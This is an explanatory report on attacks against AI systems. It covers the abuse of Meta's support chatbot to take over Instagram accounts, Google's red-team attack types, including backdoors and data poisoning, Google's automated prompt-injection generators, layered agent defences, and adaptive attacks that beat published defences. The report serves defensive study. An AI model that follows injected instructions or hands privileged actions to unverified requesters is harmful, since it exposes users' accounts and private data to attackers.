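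Instructions for the method spread on Telegram on 31 May. That weekend, intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. The cosmetics chain Sephora also lost its account. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts, and it did* reports that Meta confirms the Obama account was hacked but disputes that the hackers used this method.

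Meta discovered the flaw on the day the instructions spread, which by its own count was 44 days after the abuse began. The company has not said what alerted it, but the timing suggests it was the publicity. In March, Meta had described an AI system that stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, followed by a new password and edits to the profile. The attackers' video showed them disguising their location to appear near the target's home, which would have hidden the first of these signs.

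The support tool itself also seems to have checked the user's location. It sometimes also required a selfie, and MacRumors reports that attackers used AI to get past this check. If so, they combined a spoofed face with the flaw in the recovery process, though how they made the selfies is not public.

### Did the shutdown work?

On Monday 1 June, Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, said Meta had fixed the problem. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed a UI button* repeated one channel's claim that Meta had only removed a button from the interface and that scripts could still reach the chatbot.

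Meta contradicts this in its letter, saying that on 31 May it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from live use and cancelled every reset link the flaw had produced.

Some of the later reports can be explained without assuming that the attacks continued. An owner may notice a theft days after it happened, and Meta was sending security messages that could look like signs of an attack. The people on Telegram were selling stolen usernames, so they had a reason to say that their method still worked. The most detailed claim came from Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, who said that after the announced fix somebody took over her second account and the password on her main one changed without her knowledge. Meta's clean-up might explain the password change, since SecurityWeek reports that the company reset passwords on affected accounts, but it would not explain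 the takeover. Nobody has confirmed her claims, but some abuse may have continued.

Stone's announcement that the problem was "fixed" overstated what Meta had done. Four days later, the tool was off but not yet repaired, and Meta wrote that it would repair the check on e-mail addresses before bringing the tool back.

### Who lost what?

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, almost certainly stopped most attempts. Meta said in its letter that the attackers could log in only to accounts without it, and the hackers who published the video said the same. Their agreement with Meta is good evidence, because hackers showing off a method would rather claim that it works on every account. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported instead that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication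 entirely. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take over Instagram accounts* suggests that the confusion arose because attackers could request a reset for a protected account but could not then get into it.

Wong says that her second account did have two-factor authentication. Meta's total of 20,225 accounts can't be used to disprove this, because the company counted only accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, had their passwords reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an outsider.

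Within that definition, the true number is probably lower than Meta's count for Nebraska, which Meta calls an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*, from the newsletter this week in security, incorrectly presents the figure as a minimum ("at least" 20,225).

Where the victims live is also unclear. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all in the United States, but the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* gives 20,225 only as the total number of victims, including 30 in Maine. Nebraska had 37. The two states have roughly 3.4 million people combined, so they had about 20 victims per million. At that rate, the whole country would have fewer than 7,000. Many of the victims may well live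 abroad, though two small states are a poor sample.

An intruder could see the owner's private messages, contact details, date of birth, account history and linked accounts. Meta wrote that it did not know what, if anything, the attackers had looked at. The private messages include those other people sent to the owner, and the count does not include those people.

Meta made affected users prove their identity before they could log in again and began reviewing similar recovery tools on its other platforms. It planned to notify users on 19 June, according to ClaimDepot. Meta's shares fell by more than 5%, according to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. But investors were already worried about Meta's spending on AI. Several reporters pointed to Meta's recent layoffs, but nobody has shown that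 these caused the flaw.

No lawsuit or official inquiry over the takeovers seems to have become public. The 2024 suit concerns earlier hacks. Meta's undated *Customer support* page advertises an assistant that resets passwords on Facebook and will soon do so on Instagram. The page does not mention High Touch Support, and it is unclear whether that tool has returned.

### Was the chatbot tricked?

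Reporters and the attackers said Meta's support chatbot was tricked. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots can be persuaded, just as human support staff can. Other experts told Reuters that the attack was a kind of prompt injection.

In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". According to Meta, the bug meant that the system did not check whether the address in the request matched the one on the account, so it sent the reset link when it should have rejected the request.

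| | The chatbot was tricked | Separate code failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| What should have refused the request | The model | The software that sends reset links |
| Does the attacker's wording matter? | Yes, some versions will work better than others | No, any clear request will do |
| Would a human agent have prevented it? | Yes, if harder to fool | Only by checking the address personally |
| Repair | Train the model to refuse, or take away its power to reset passwords | Add the missing check |

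The known details of the attack fit Meta's explanation better. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts* quotes the message from one video, a polite request to link a new address. The message contains no command to ignore earlier instructions and hardly any pretext. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, thought this barely counted as prompt injection and blamed Meta for letting a support bot complete an account takeover in one go.

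His objection holds even if Meta's letter is entirely true. "As intended" describes only the chatbot, which Meta chose to connect to a system that could give away an account. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". This is the same missing check, viewed as a design fault instead of a bug.

Meta has not published the chatbot's instructions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was also supposed to check who was asking. The video shows the bot linking a new address and sending a code to it, while Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address that did not belong to the account. These may be two descriptions of one process, or the letter may leave out a step.

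### The confused deputy

Under either explanation, Meta's system was what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose a backup program on a shared computer can read everyone's files. A user who is not allowed to open her colleague's salary records asks the program to back them up into her own folder. The program checks only its own permission to read them, so she gets a copy without breaking into anything or lying to the program.

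The attackers weren't authorized to reset the victim's Instagram password, but Meta's system was. If they tricked the chatbot, then the chatbot was the "confused deputy", the program that misused its authority on their behalf. If Meta is right, the deputy was the recovery software behind the chatbot, which may have treated any request from the support tool as already checked.

The usual remedy is to have the assistant act with the permissions of the person asking. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts*, a post on his personal weblog, Dan (2026) criticises Meta for giving the chatbot unrestricted access to its systems instead of the access of the human talking to it. The remedy works well for someone who has logged in. For example, the assistant can change your privacy settings, because you could change them yourself, but not anybody else's.

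Account recovery is harder because a locked-out owner has no more access than a thief, so a tool limited to the caller's permissions could help neither. The tool needs some extra authority, and the safest kind lets it send a reset code only to an address or phone number already on file for the account. Every code will then go to the owner, however often or persuasively a thief asks.

### What would have prevented the takeovers?

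That check on the address would have stopped the attack whichever explanation is right, as long as ordinary software carried it out and the chatbot could not override it. Meta's own Rule of Two supports such a check, since it requires a person or another reliable check to supervise an agent this powerful.

The check shuts out owners who have also lost their old e-mail address. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, the assistant's tasks included relinking lost addresses, so Meta can't refuse every new address. For those owners, it could require stronger proof of identity, send a warning to the old address and wait a few days before changing the address. Some people would find that infuriating, especially if a thief was using their account in the meantime.

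Requiring two-factor authentication for everyone would have prevented nearly all of the known takeovers. But more people who lose their phones would be locked out and need account recovery. If Meta's explanation is correct, the attackers didn't need prompt injection, so training the model to resist it would have done little.

Meta could also have caught the abuse much sooner. According to Meta, the system should never have sent a reset link to an address that was not already on the account, so an engineer could have set an alarm for the first such link. The 20,225 resets averaged about 460 a day over the 44 days, although many probably came in the last weekend and some may have been genuine.

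If Meta is right about the cause, testing the model alone would probably have missed the flaw. In such a test, engineers send the model requests and judge its responses, often with a simple stand-in for the software it controls. The stand-in would have rejected the new address when the model passed it on, because the engineer who wrote the stand-in would have believed that the real software did too.

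Testing the whole system is easier. A tester opens an account with one e-mail address, asks the tool to send a password reset to another, and checks whether it arrives. This takes a few minutes and no knowledge of machine learning. The test can also reveal that the model is easy to trick, but for this purpose the tester should repeat it with many wordings, because one may work after nine others fail.

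## How does Google anticipate attacks on its AI systems?

Google has had the most practice with Gmail, where spammers manipulate both the messages the filter reads and the reports it learns from. Its newer products give attackers more ways to attack, because Gemini can now read a user's mail, run code and operate a browser. To prepare, Google employs people to attack its own systems, runs automated attacks on Gemini and puts layers of checks around the model.

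### Gmail's spam filter

Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly try to poison Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google security researcher Bursztein (2018) counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say whether any of them changed what the filter let through.

His main remedy is to limit how much a small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data. Suppose a million honest users send one report each, and a spammer with 5,000 accounts sends 400 from each. The spammer's two million reports make up two-thirds of the total. If the filter counts at most five reports per account, his share falls to

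25,000 ÷ 1,025,000 ≈ 2.4%,

and he would need 400,000 accounts to get it back to two-thirds. That makes accounts the expensive part of the attack, though attackers adapt to this too. Bursztein blames limits on how often an account can act for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

Engineers can also run a newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same mail and look for large differences in the results. Before release, the new filter has to pass a test on a fixed collection of known attacks and ordinary messages, which should expose poisoning that has made the filter much worse.

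Attackers also use reports to harm others. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein therefore advises against letting reports directly trigger a penalty. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake approval paid for it, because attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to cover their tracks.

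Other spammers disguise the message instead of tampering with the training data. One noticed that when an e-mail included the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He added a first copy full of the names of reputable websites, which the filter read but the recipient never saw. The resizing trick against image classifiers also exploits a difference between what the software processes and what a person sees.

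Bursztein expects that an attack nobody predicted will eventually get past any classifier. In his experience, new attacks tend to follow a product launch or a rise in the profit from abusing a product. He recommends deciding in advance who will respond and how they can pause the system while they repair it.

### Reading misspelled words

A text classifier takes numbers as input, so a program called a vectorizer first converts each word. Many vectorizers look words up in a fixed vocabulary. A spammer can defeat these by replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, so that the word no longer matches its vocabulary entry.

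Google built a vectorizer called RETVec to withstand such changes. It has no vocabulary (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, *RETVec*, 2023). Instead, it takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's standard code number as 24 binary digits, for a total of 384 digits. A small neural network then compresses these into 256 numbers.

The researchers trained the network on words in 157 languages and some random strings. For each word, they made 16 versions with deliberate typing errors and four without. They introduced up to four errors per word by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping characters. Training then taught the network to represent different versions of the same word with similar numbers, so a classifier that has learned to flag "lottery" should also flag "lotteyr".

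In tests on four collections of text, classifiers that used RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the best alternative. The advantage grew to as much as 15% when a fifth of the words contained typos. Defences often make a model worse on normal inputs, but RETVec had this effect on only one of the three types of classifier. It doesn't help against a spammer who rewrites a message in different, correctly spelled words.

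Google (2023) reports that after it replaced the vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier, the detection rate rose by 38% and false positives fell by 19.4%. The classifier also used specialised processors 83% less.

The 38% rise in spam detection presumably describes one classifier, or only the messages that are hard for Gmail's other defences to classify. A rise that large is possible only if the old classifier caught no more than about 72% of spam, whereas Gmail as a whole blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Google does not explain what the 38% covers, so nobody outside the company can work out how much less spam reached users.

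### The AI red team

Gmail's engineers can learn from a steady supply of real attacks, but newer AI products have faced far fewer. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, give this scarcity as a reason for having a red team. Defenders usually study past break-ins, and when there have been few, a red team has to invent realistic ones.

The team's work is part of Google's Secure AI Framework, which the company introduced in June 2023. The framework has six elements:

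- extend existing security practices to AI
- include AI in the monitoring and response that cover other systems
- automate defences
- use consistent controls across the company
- adjust those controls quickly as tests and attacks reveal problems
- judge each AI system's risks within the business process it serves

These aims would suit almost any software. Google kept them broad partly because it expected most attacks on real AI systems to be ordinary hacking. The thefts of passwords and models in 2026 suggest that it was right.

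In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) list the six types of attack they consider most realistic.

| Attack | Google's example |
|---|---|
| Prompt attack | A phisher adds white text on a white background, telling an AI mail filter to call the message legitimate |
| Training-data extraction | Someone types the start of a sentence about a colleague, and an autocomplete model finishes it with something from private e-mails |
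| Backdoor | A student changes an essay-grading model so that one word earns the best grade |
| Adversarial example | Someone adds calculated noise to a selfie, and a gallery of celebrities accepts it |
| Poisoning | Someone buys expired websites about a politician and fills them with praise for a model to learn from |
| Exfiltration | A rival copies the model file, or trains a copy on the model's answers |

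Google has since had to deal with exfiltration by questioning on a large scale, in the campaigns against Gemini.

The essay grader example shows why a company needs to consider more than one kind of attack. Developers train a language model to grade students' essays and protect it against prompt injection, so writing "give this essay an A" no longer works. But they forget to restrict access to the model. A student finds it and trains it for a few more rounds so that it gives the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity".

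In a variation, the student can reach the training data but not the model. He inserts "Serendipity" into all the essays that already have the best grade. When the developers train the model with their own software, it learns to associate the word with good work, which creates the backdoor for him.

Testing would probably miss both attacks, because the model grades essays normally unless they contain the word. A tester could have the model grade each essay twice, once with a suspicious word added, but would first have to guess the word. It is much easier to restrict who can change the model and the data, and to keep a record of changes. Fabian and Crisp also conclude from the team's exercises that ordinary access controls greatly reduce the risk of poisoning and backdoors. They are less optimistic about prompt attacks, which may need several layers of defence.

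By 2026 the red team still used the same six types, but its emphasis had changed. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the "vast majority" of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. They think a model on its own is an unattractive target unless the attacker wants to steal it, but one that can read business documents or unlock a front door is worth hijacking. Meta's support tool fits this view, since the attackers wanted only its power to reset passwords.

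Each exercise starts with a threat model. The team often joins Google's conventional red team, because a real attacker might break into an office computer first and use that access to poison a model. Members may attack only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and manages. They may not touch real customers' data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They also keep a detailed log of their actions, which the defenders later compare with what the defenders noticed.

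The rules rightly forbid bribing or threatening anyone, but real criminals do bribe insiders, so the exercises necessarily understate what such attackers can achieve. Google publishes the team's methods but not how many weaknesses the team has found or how many the company has fixed, so the team's effect is hard for outsiders to judge.

### How Google estimates the risk of prompt injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red team found the first successful injections in its tests by hand, but could not retest new versions of Gemini as fast as they were developed. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, therefore built a system that attacks Gemini automatically.

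Existing automatic tests were little help, because most are designed to make a model produce offensive or dangerous content, and sending an e-mail is not in itself offensive or dangerous. A model that never produces hate speech could still send a user's passport number to a thief if it treated the thief's request as a legitimate instruction.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a basic scenario in which an AI agent can read and send e-mail. The user has mentioned something private earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, and now asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address, and fails if it just summarises the message.

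The attacker controls only that e-mail. He may guess that people ask for summaries, but he doesn't know the secret or the rest of the conversation. This matters because he can send the same e-mail to a million people if it works on any conversation, but otherwise has to write one for each victim.

Shi and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a formula. Let x be his text, u the user's side of the conversation, d the secret and M the model's response. The score A is 1 if the response really calls the function that sends d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for

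x* = arg max E[A(M(u, d, x), d)],

the text with the highest average score over all the conversations and secrets it might meet. He can't calculate that average, because he can't see other people's conversations, so he practises on invented ones.

For each attack scenario, Google creates 2,000 artificial conversations, each with its own secret, and divides them into sets for developing attacks, checking them and the final test. The 12 published scenarios combine three kinds of secret (passport numbers, social security numbers and password-reset codes), two text formats, and two ways of getting the secret out (by e-mail or through a shared calendar event). Google also tests attacks with other aims, such as making payments.

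Four programs generate the attacks:

- **Actor-critic.** One model writes an injection. Gemini returns the probability that it would make the call the attacker wants, and a critic model uses this to suggest improvements.
- **Beam search.** The program starts with a blunt request for the secret and adds random tokens to the end. It keeps the ones that raise the probability, so the finished attack usually ends in gibberish.
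- **Tree of attacks with pruning (TAP).** A model writes many versions and drops the weak ones. It sees only Gemini's text, with no probabilities.
- **Linear generation.** A model rewrites successful attacks for new situations. This produces thousands of varied examples, which Google mainly uses for training Gemini.

Scoring an attack only by whether it steals the secret is a problem for TAP, though not for the first two, because a near miss and a hopeless failure both score zero. Shi and colleagues instead measured how many edits would turn Gemini's response into the call they wanted. A response that starts an e-mail to the attacker but leaves out the passport number needs fewer edits than a polite summary, so TAP keeps working on the text that produced it.

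Shi and colleagues give the attacker access to probabilities that Gemini users don't normally see. They argue that outsiders can often approximate these probabilities indirectly, much as Ilyas and colleagues estimated an image classifier's gradient from its answers.

The attacks practise on 25 to 50 conversations at a time, chosen at random so that they don't come to depend on one conversation's details. Google then tries each finished injection on 500 conversations that played no part in its development:

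attack success rate = conversations in which the secret reached the attacker ÷ conversations tested.

Google reports the success rate of the best injection from each generator and the number of queries needed to create it. In every scenario, at least one generator produced an injection that succeeded more than 70% of the time against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences.

Choosing the best of several injections by their scores on the final test slightly overstates the success rate. If 20 injections each had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score on 500 conversations would typically be about 54% by chance. This is a minor fault in a security test, and it errs on the side of caution.

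A bigger limitation is that the success rate isn't really the risk. The test assumes that Gemini has already opened the attacker's e-mail, and it leaves out the product's other defences. A fuller estimate, with invented figures, might start with a million hostile e-mails. If Gemini opened 5% of them, the injection worked in 10% of those cases and the other defences missed 2% of the successful ones, the number of thefts would be

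1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 100.

Google's method measures only the 10%, which is useful for comparing successive versions of Gemini but doesn't measure how many users will lose something. To measure the 2%, engineers would have to test the other defences on injections that had already fooled the model, for the same reason that Facebook's layers need testing on the attacks that reach them.

### The layers around Gemini

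Google's newest description of its defences, *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, covers an agent that can browse websites, run code and work across a user's files. In one example, a user asks why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini opens the electricity company's website, collects old bills from the user's mail and writes a program to compare them. But a fake promotional e-mail in the inbox could contain instructions for Gemini to send private details to an outside address.

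| Layer | What it does | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated virtual machine | Runs the browser and code on a walled-off computer in Google's cloud | Hostile code reaching other systems |
| Content classifiers | Scan web pages, e-mails and files before the model plans its next step | Hidden instructions reaching the model |
| Checks within the model | Help it treat documents as information to read | Instructions that the classifiers missed |
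| Link rules | Limit which addresses Gemini can open or send data to | Private data leaking through a link |
| Policy Guardian | Inspects commands, programs, file changes and outgoing requests before they run | Harmful code, whether or not an attacker caused it |
| Action Safety Agent | Reviews proposed actions and asks the user to confirm serious ones | Actions the user never wanted |
| User takeover | Hands the browser to the user for some sensitive steps | The agent carrying out those steps itself |

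In the example, the classifiers should catch the fake e-mail first. If they miss it, the model should ignore the e-mail's instructions. If the model follows them, the link rules should still block the outside address.

Like the hard limits in Meta's Rule of Two, the link rules don't depend on a model recognising the attack. But they cover only the cases that the people who wrote them thought of, and an attacker could still get data out through an address on the permitted list.

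An injection can leak private details through the address of a picture as well as a page, and a picture requires no click because the app loads it automatically. Google said in its 2025 account that Gemini does not display pictures from outside addresses, which closes this route. Gemini also checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious ones with a note that they were removed.

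According to the same account, if the injection classifier flags everything that Gemini would read, Gemini refuses to answer. If it flags only one of several e-mails, Gemini drops that one and answers from the rest. The user then sees a notice with a link to more information. Gemini also surrounds outside text with reminders to stick to the user's task. These reminders are easy to add, but they are just more text for the model to interpret.

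The Policy Guardian has a wider purpose than detecting hidden instructions. Even without them, an agent can do damage while trying to finish a task, for example by running a command that affects far more files than it needs to. Google uses fixed rules to decide some cases quickly and a language model to examine others.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps up with new attacks on Workspace, the group of products that includes Gmail and Docs. Google learns of new attacks from its human and automated red teams, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each one, check that it isn't a duplicate and assign someone to deal with it. A program then generates variations of it.

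Fixed rules are the quickest to change because engineers can block a particular pattern of text by editing a central settings file. They can also restrict which tools an agent uses one after another, for instance by stopping it from sending mail immediately after reading a message from a stranger. Retraining a classifier takes longer but can cover variations that a simple pattern would miss.

Google measures a defence by running the same attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and then off. Many of the test attacks are variations of known ones, so a good result is stronger evidence that the defence handles similar attacks than that it would handle a new kind. Gavish reports that training has made Gemini much better at ignoring injections, but gives no success rates.

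### Agents in Chrome

A browser agent is riskier than an agent that summarises mail, because it works on websites where the user has already logged in. Google introduced its browser agent, auto browse, on 28 January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), it can shop for the user or compare prices on airline and hotel websites.

Google had published the security design the month before. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) names indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to all browsers with AI agents. Chrome's agent reads text written by strangers, has access to private accounts and can take actions. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent that combines all three needs reliable supervision.

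Some of that supervision comes from a second model, the User Alignment Critic. The main model reads the page and proposes an action, such as clicking a button. The critic compares the action with what the user asked for and approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the main model tries another plan, and after several rejections it can hand control back to the user.

The critic receives only a short description of the action, not the page, so an instruction hidden in a review can't reach it directly. The supervising agents that Meta was considering might read the same hostile text as the agents they supervise. Google's protection is still incomplete, because the attacker may already control the model that writes the description. The critic can also approve a bad action that fits the task. If a user asks for a good kettle and a fake review leads the agent to choose the attacker's, adding that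 kettle to the basket looks like what the user wanted.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. Browsers have long kept sites apart, so that a page from one can't read a page from another. An agent that moves freely between sites could undo this protection by carrying data across. Google's design gives each task two lists of origins (roughly, website addresses). The agent can read from origins on both lists but can act only on those on the second. A separate check, which has no access to web content, determines whether a new origin is relevant enough to add.

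Suppose someone uses the agent to shop for shoes while logged in to a bank. An attacker has posted a review with instructions for the agent to look up the bank balance and post it on another site. The bank is unrelated to shoes, so the check should keep the bank's site off both lists. The check would not stop the agent from posting the customer's home address in a public review on the shop's own site.

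The version that Parker described in December 2025 was simpler than the full design and kept only the list of sites on which the agent can act. Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Google Cloud still presents the critic and the origin limits as central to the design in its later account of auto browse. When the model writes a web address itself, a fixed rule also limits it to known public addresses, to stop it from hiding private data in the address.

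Chrome requires the user's approval before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read. Parker says the agent "will try to" stop for permission before making a purchase or sending a message. It may not always stop, because it has to recognise that a button completes a purchase, and shops label their buttons in many ways. Users may also approve out of habit, as critics of Meta's rule pointed out.

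While the agent works, a classifier checks every page for injections and can block actions that result from them. Google tests the whole design by building hostile websites in an isolated environment and sending the agent to them. Researchers write the first attacks, and language models produce more. The tests focus on social media posts and advertisements, where one attacker can reach many people, and on lasting harm such as unauthorized payments and stolen passwords. Engineers see immediately whether a change to Chrome has raised or lowered the attacks' success rate.

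Google also pays outsiders who break these protections. Qualifying failures include actions taken without the required confirmation and data theft that the user had no real chance to stop (The Hacker News, 2025). Shortly before Google's announcement, the research firm Gartner had advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks (The Hacker News, 2025). Parker's design addresses part of that concern, but he published no attack success rates, so a company deciding whether to lift such a ban would have to run its own tests.

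## Do the defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most defences that try to make a language model harder to fool have failed against attacks designed to beat them. Companies use two strategies against prompt injection. One is to make the model more resistant through training and classifiers. The other is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool it and to limit what it can then do, by restricting its permissions, requiring confirmation and separating trusted from untrusted data. Limits hold up better, but an agent under tight limits completes fewer tasks. Google's layered defences for Gemini combine both strategies.

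### Old attacks are an easy test

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of published attacks. A filter can do well on such a test by learning what those attacks look like, but a real attacker can keep rewriting an injection until one version gets through. Security researchers therefore put more trust in tests that use adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the specific defence being tested.

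In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

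| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96–100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

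Model Armor is a Google product and PromptGuard is Meta's. Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model tries to take the same action again, the instruction probably came from the data rather than the user. Injections developed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

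The tests favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, against the filters, could see each filter's confidence score. A fraudster who cannot see inside the system would not have those scores. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people, with only limited information and feedback, beat every defence they faced. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them and an automated search in 69%, but a defence counted as beaten if any one of several hundred people got past it.

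Filters are still useful despite these results. Most of the injections that researchers have found on the open web use stock phrases, and a filter can easily stop many of those. But that success is only weak evidence that a product is safe from an attacker who targets it specifically.

### Gemini before and after training

Google DeepMind had the same experience with its own model. It trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with the responses the model should have given, then ran new attacks against it. Shi and colleagues compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0. In each scenario, the attacker tried to obtain a passport number.

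| Scenario and attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| E-mail, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| E-mail, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%. This must mean percentage points, because the six rates average 89% before training and 42% after it. The relative reduction is 53%.

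The training worked best against beam search, which usually produces gibberish, and worst against TAP, which writes in ordinary language. The training included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP still nearly always succeeded with the calendar. The tests used the same attack programs as the training, so a new kind of attack could do better than any of these.

Before making the new attacks, Google tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections it had developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on this fixed test.

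Google added another defence by warning the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario then fell sharply, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. This supports layering defences, but the warning would also hinder a user who wants Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues admit that the warning may suit this simple test better than real use.

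They also found that more capable models were not automatically safer. A model that follows instructions better can also be better at following an attacker's instructions.

### What does a 1% success rate mean?

In one of Anthropic's tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, which called this a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. A rate that low sounds safe, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

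1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A rate limit slows the attacker down. With five attempts a day, he has a 4.9% chance of succeeding on the first day, but a 63% chance of succeeding within 20 days unless he gives up or somebody notices him.

Account bans reduce the total as well. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. Then every attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9.9% chance of a ban, and the chance that success comes first is

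1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

If the attacker has ten accounts, however, his chance goes back up to 62%, so bans work only if new accounts are expensive.

Both measures are weaker against indirect injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's assistant. He can send one e-mail to many people instead of targeting the same person repeatedly.

The attacker will probably want to practise first, though, and query limits do slow that down. TAP needed 2,160 queries to develop its best injection against Gemini 2.5. At 100 queries a day, that takes about three weeks, or just over two days with ten accounts. Money is not much of an obstacle, since Shi and colleagues found that a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to make.

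Attempts are not really independent, either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's test results for a model from 2025. VentureBeat reports results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column shows the results expected if attempts were independent.

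| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. In the extreme case, a model might always fail in 1% of situations and never in the rest. A hundred attempts in one situation would then be no better than one, and the attacker's overall chance would stay at 1%.

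The simple calculation underestimates the chance of success for an attacker who learns from his failures. If his chance per attempt doubles from 1% to 2% after the first 50 attempts, his chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 78% instead of 63%. The calculation is therefore a rough guide that can be too high or too low. A company should measure success over many attempts rather than extrapolate from one.

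### The latest figures

Some developers now publish such measurements, and the most favourable are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison from July in which a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
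| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

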